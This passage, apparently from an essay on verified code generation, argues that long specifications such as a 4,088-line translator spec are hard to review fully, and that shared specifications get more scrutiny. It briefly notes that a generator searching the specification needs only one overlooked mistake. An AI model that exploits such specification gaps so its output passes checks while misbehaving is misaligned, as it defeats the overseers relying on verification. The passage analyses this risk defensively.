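Long specifications make the problem worse. Henniger and colleagues' specification for their Djinnlang translator has 4,088 lines. Suppose that reviewers overlook a harmful mistake in one line in 1,000, and that mistakes in different lines are independent. Then the chance that no line contains an overlooked harmful mistake is 0.999⁴⁰⁸⁸, or about 1.7%. A generator that searches the specification needs to find only one of these mistakes. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, and Djinnlang's requirement that the answer be unique catches some of them, but reviewers would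 have to be extraordinarily reliable to make up for the length.

The top-level theorem can be short, such as "the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes", but reviewers still have to read the definitions it depends on. For a compiler, these include a description of the whole programming language.

Review works best for specifications that many projects share, such as a published encryption standard, because every new user may notice a mistake and developers can test independent programs against each other. That is how the swapped fields in Philipp's project were found. A specification that one company writes for its own software has fewer readers, and often there is nothing to compare it with.
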